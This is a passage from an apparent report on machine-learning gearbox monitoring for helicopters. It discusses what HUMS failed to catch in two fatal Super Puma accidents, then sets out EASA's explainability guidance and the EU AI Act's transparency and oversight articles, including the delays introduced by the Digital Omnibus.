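Experts design an indicator around how they expect damage to appear, and they can be wrong. The CAA found that defects affected the indicators in many different ways, and that some made an indicator fall when engineers were watching for a rise. GE's model can help detect such defects because it reacts to any unusual combination of indicator values, but it cannot help if the damage leaves every indicator unchanged. For example, the Super Pumas' HUMS could not detect damage to the rotor mast bearing, a common source of metal in the oil.

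Two accidents show how serious this limit can be. On 1 April 2009, an AS332 L2 Super Puma (G-REDL) crashed off Scotland, killing all 16 people on board. The UK Air Accidents Investigation Branch reported in 2011 that a planet gear in the main gearbox had broken through metal fatigue. Planet gears circle a central gear inside a toothed ring. A week and 36 flying hours before the crash, engineers had found a metal particle on a chip detector. They acted on it but did not recognise it as a sign that the gear was failing. After that, the existing detection methods gave no further indication. The investigators also found that a ring of magnets in the gearbox had made the detector less likely to catch debris.

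A metal particle is a very easy warning to understand, but the engineers still needed to know which part it came from. The accident is therefore evidence against relying only on simple signals, as well as against relying on HUMS.

On 29 April 2016, an EC225 Super Puma, LN-OJF, lost its main rotor near Turøy in Norway, killing all 13 people on board. The Accident Investigation Board Norway reported in 2018 that a planet gear had broken from fatigue. The crack had started at a tiny pit in the gear's bearing surface and grown beneath it, releasing few particles. The board concluded that nobody had anticipated or assessed this type of failure, and that the helicopter's monitoring systems were unlikely to detect it.

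Planet gears are hard to monitor because they move around inside the gearbox while the sensors are fixed to the housing. A black-box model that used the raw vibration might find signs of damage that the indicators discard, but two accidents are far too few to train or test one. If the crack did not change the vibration at the sensors, no classifier could have found it. When European regulators let the type fly again in October 2016, they required a planet gear design with a better record, earlier replacement and more frequent inspections, which protect passengers even when monitoring fails.

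In December 2011 the CAA wrote that a system like GE's would raise the monitoring of helicopter transmissions to a satisfactory level. That may be true for damage that alters the indicators, but the Norwegian accident shows that a fatal crack can develop without producing enough signal for the monitor to detect it.

### What EASA asks of an explanation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its Concept Paper on machine learning in March 2024 as early guidance for companies seeking approval. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

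EASA distinguishes two groups who need this information. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators need detailed insight into the model to find errors, unwanted bias and the limits of its competence. Pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers need explanations that help them do their jobs. An engineer who receives a gearbox alert belongs to the second group, though she may join the first if she later has to work out why the monitor failed.

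For developers and investigators, EASA accepts explanations of the whole model or of single outputs, including heatmaps and local approximations like those LIME produces. These are post hoc methods for black boxes, so EASA does not require an interpretable model. But it also says that explainability is impractical without confidence in the system's performance, which has to come from controlled data, testing and other evidence. An explanation therefore cannot replace the validation that London wanted.

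For the people who use the system, EASA proposes five attributes of a good explanation. The gearbox examples are invented:

| Attribute | What EASA expects | Example for a gearbox alert |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | A clear form that the user can take in during the task | "Vibration once per turn is rising", not "FSA_SO1" |
| Relevance | Enough information to judge whether a decision or action is appropriate | The indicators behind the alert and any recent maintenance |
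| Level of abstraction | Detail that suits the task, the situation and the user's expertise and trust | A summary for the duty engineer, full charts for a specialist |
| Timeliness | Information when the user needs it, with more on request | An explanation before the next flight |
| Validity | A valid explanation for each output that matters to the task | The indicators named really did cause the alert |

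Validity is the closest to requiring that an explanation be faithful. GE's influence factors were faithful for the cracked pinion, but not for the input shaft whose alert came from a relationship between two indicators. EASA also recognises that a long explanation takes effort to absorb and can slow people down in an emergency.

How much explanation users need depends on how much authority the system has:

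| Level | What the system does | Explanation for the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Supplies information | No requirement beyond existing rules for displays |
| 1B | Supports a decision that the user makes | Enough to use the output in deciding |
| 2A | Carries out set tasks under the user's oversight | Feedback on its decisions and actions |
| 2B | Works out solutions jointly with the user | Enough to discuss and negotiate |
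| 3A | Acts alone unless the user overrides it | Enough to know when to override |
| 3B | Acts with no user involved | None |

A monitor that only draws attention to unusual vibration would probably be at Level 1A, and one that recommends removing the gearbox at Level 1B. Many monitors would therefore need no explanation beyond what existing display rules require. At Level 3B there is no operator to receive an explanation, but developers and investigators still need to understand the system. For systems on board an aircraft, EASA expects a crash-resistant recording of inputs and outputs.

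EASA also restricts where companies can use machine learning. Aviation engineers assign software and hardware a development assurance level, from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, through B, C and D as the possible consequences become less severe. In Issue 2, EASA said it would initially accept models trained on labelled examples only at level C or below. For models trained without labels, such as GE's, the limit was level D. These limits apply no matter how well a model's output is explained.

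EASA therefore demands more evidence when the consequences of failure are more serious, and keeps machine learning out of the most critical functions, rather than prescribing a simpler model. In practice this can still favour systems that people can follow. EASA reports that aviation's high safety standards have pushed some applicants back towards knowledge-based AI, which works from explicit facts and logic. They may choose it because learned models are so hard to prove safe, even though no rule forbids black boxes as such.

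EASA has since started to turn this guidance into rules. It published its first formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that the proposal covers systems that assist people or work with them, and that comments closed in March 2026. In September, EASA had not yet published its responses or a second proposal, which will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

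In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 3 of the Concept Paper, which adds advanced automation (Level 3), reinforcement learning and symbolic AI. Comments closed on 12 August. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still called Issue 3 a proposal and added a Level 0 for automated analysis with no direct user and no link to decisions. It also wrote that the level of explanation should suit "the safety and operational context", which again does not rule out a black box.

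### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies across industries, and three of its articles are relevant to explanations. Article 13 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that their operation is transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires oversight by people who can understand the system's abilities and limits, guard against relying on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. When an organisation uses certain high-risk systems to make a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives that person a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

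None of these articles requires an interpretable model. Article 13 concerns whether users can interpret the output, and a black-box model with clear instructions and adequate explanations could satisfy it. The maker would still have to show that the explanations help users interpret the output, which is harder than adding a heatmap.

The EU postponed many of the high-risk rules in 2026 through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review. When it proposed the change, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) blamed missing technical standards and delays in appointing the authorities and bodies that would check compliance. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates for high-risk systems, which apply to Articles 13 and 14 as follows:

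| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under the safety laws in Annex I, Section A, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

It is less clear when Article 86 applies. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026 and appears to have kept that date. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. However, Article 86 relies on the definition of a high-risk system, which is in Chapter III. Either way, the article matters little for machine monitoring, because it covers only systems listed in Annex III and excludes those for critical infrastructure, such as a safety monitor at a waterworks.

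Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aircraft, because the Act leaves the details to aviation law. Article 108 requires the EU to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes aviation rules for AI, and EASA drafted NPA 2025-07 in response to those requirements. The date by which a new helicopter monitor must comply therefore depends on when the EU adopts EASA's rules and on their provisions on maintenance, rather than on either date in the table.
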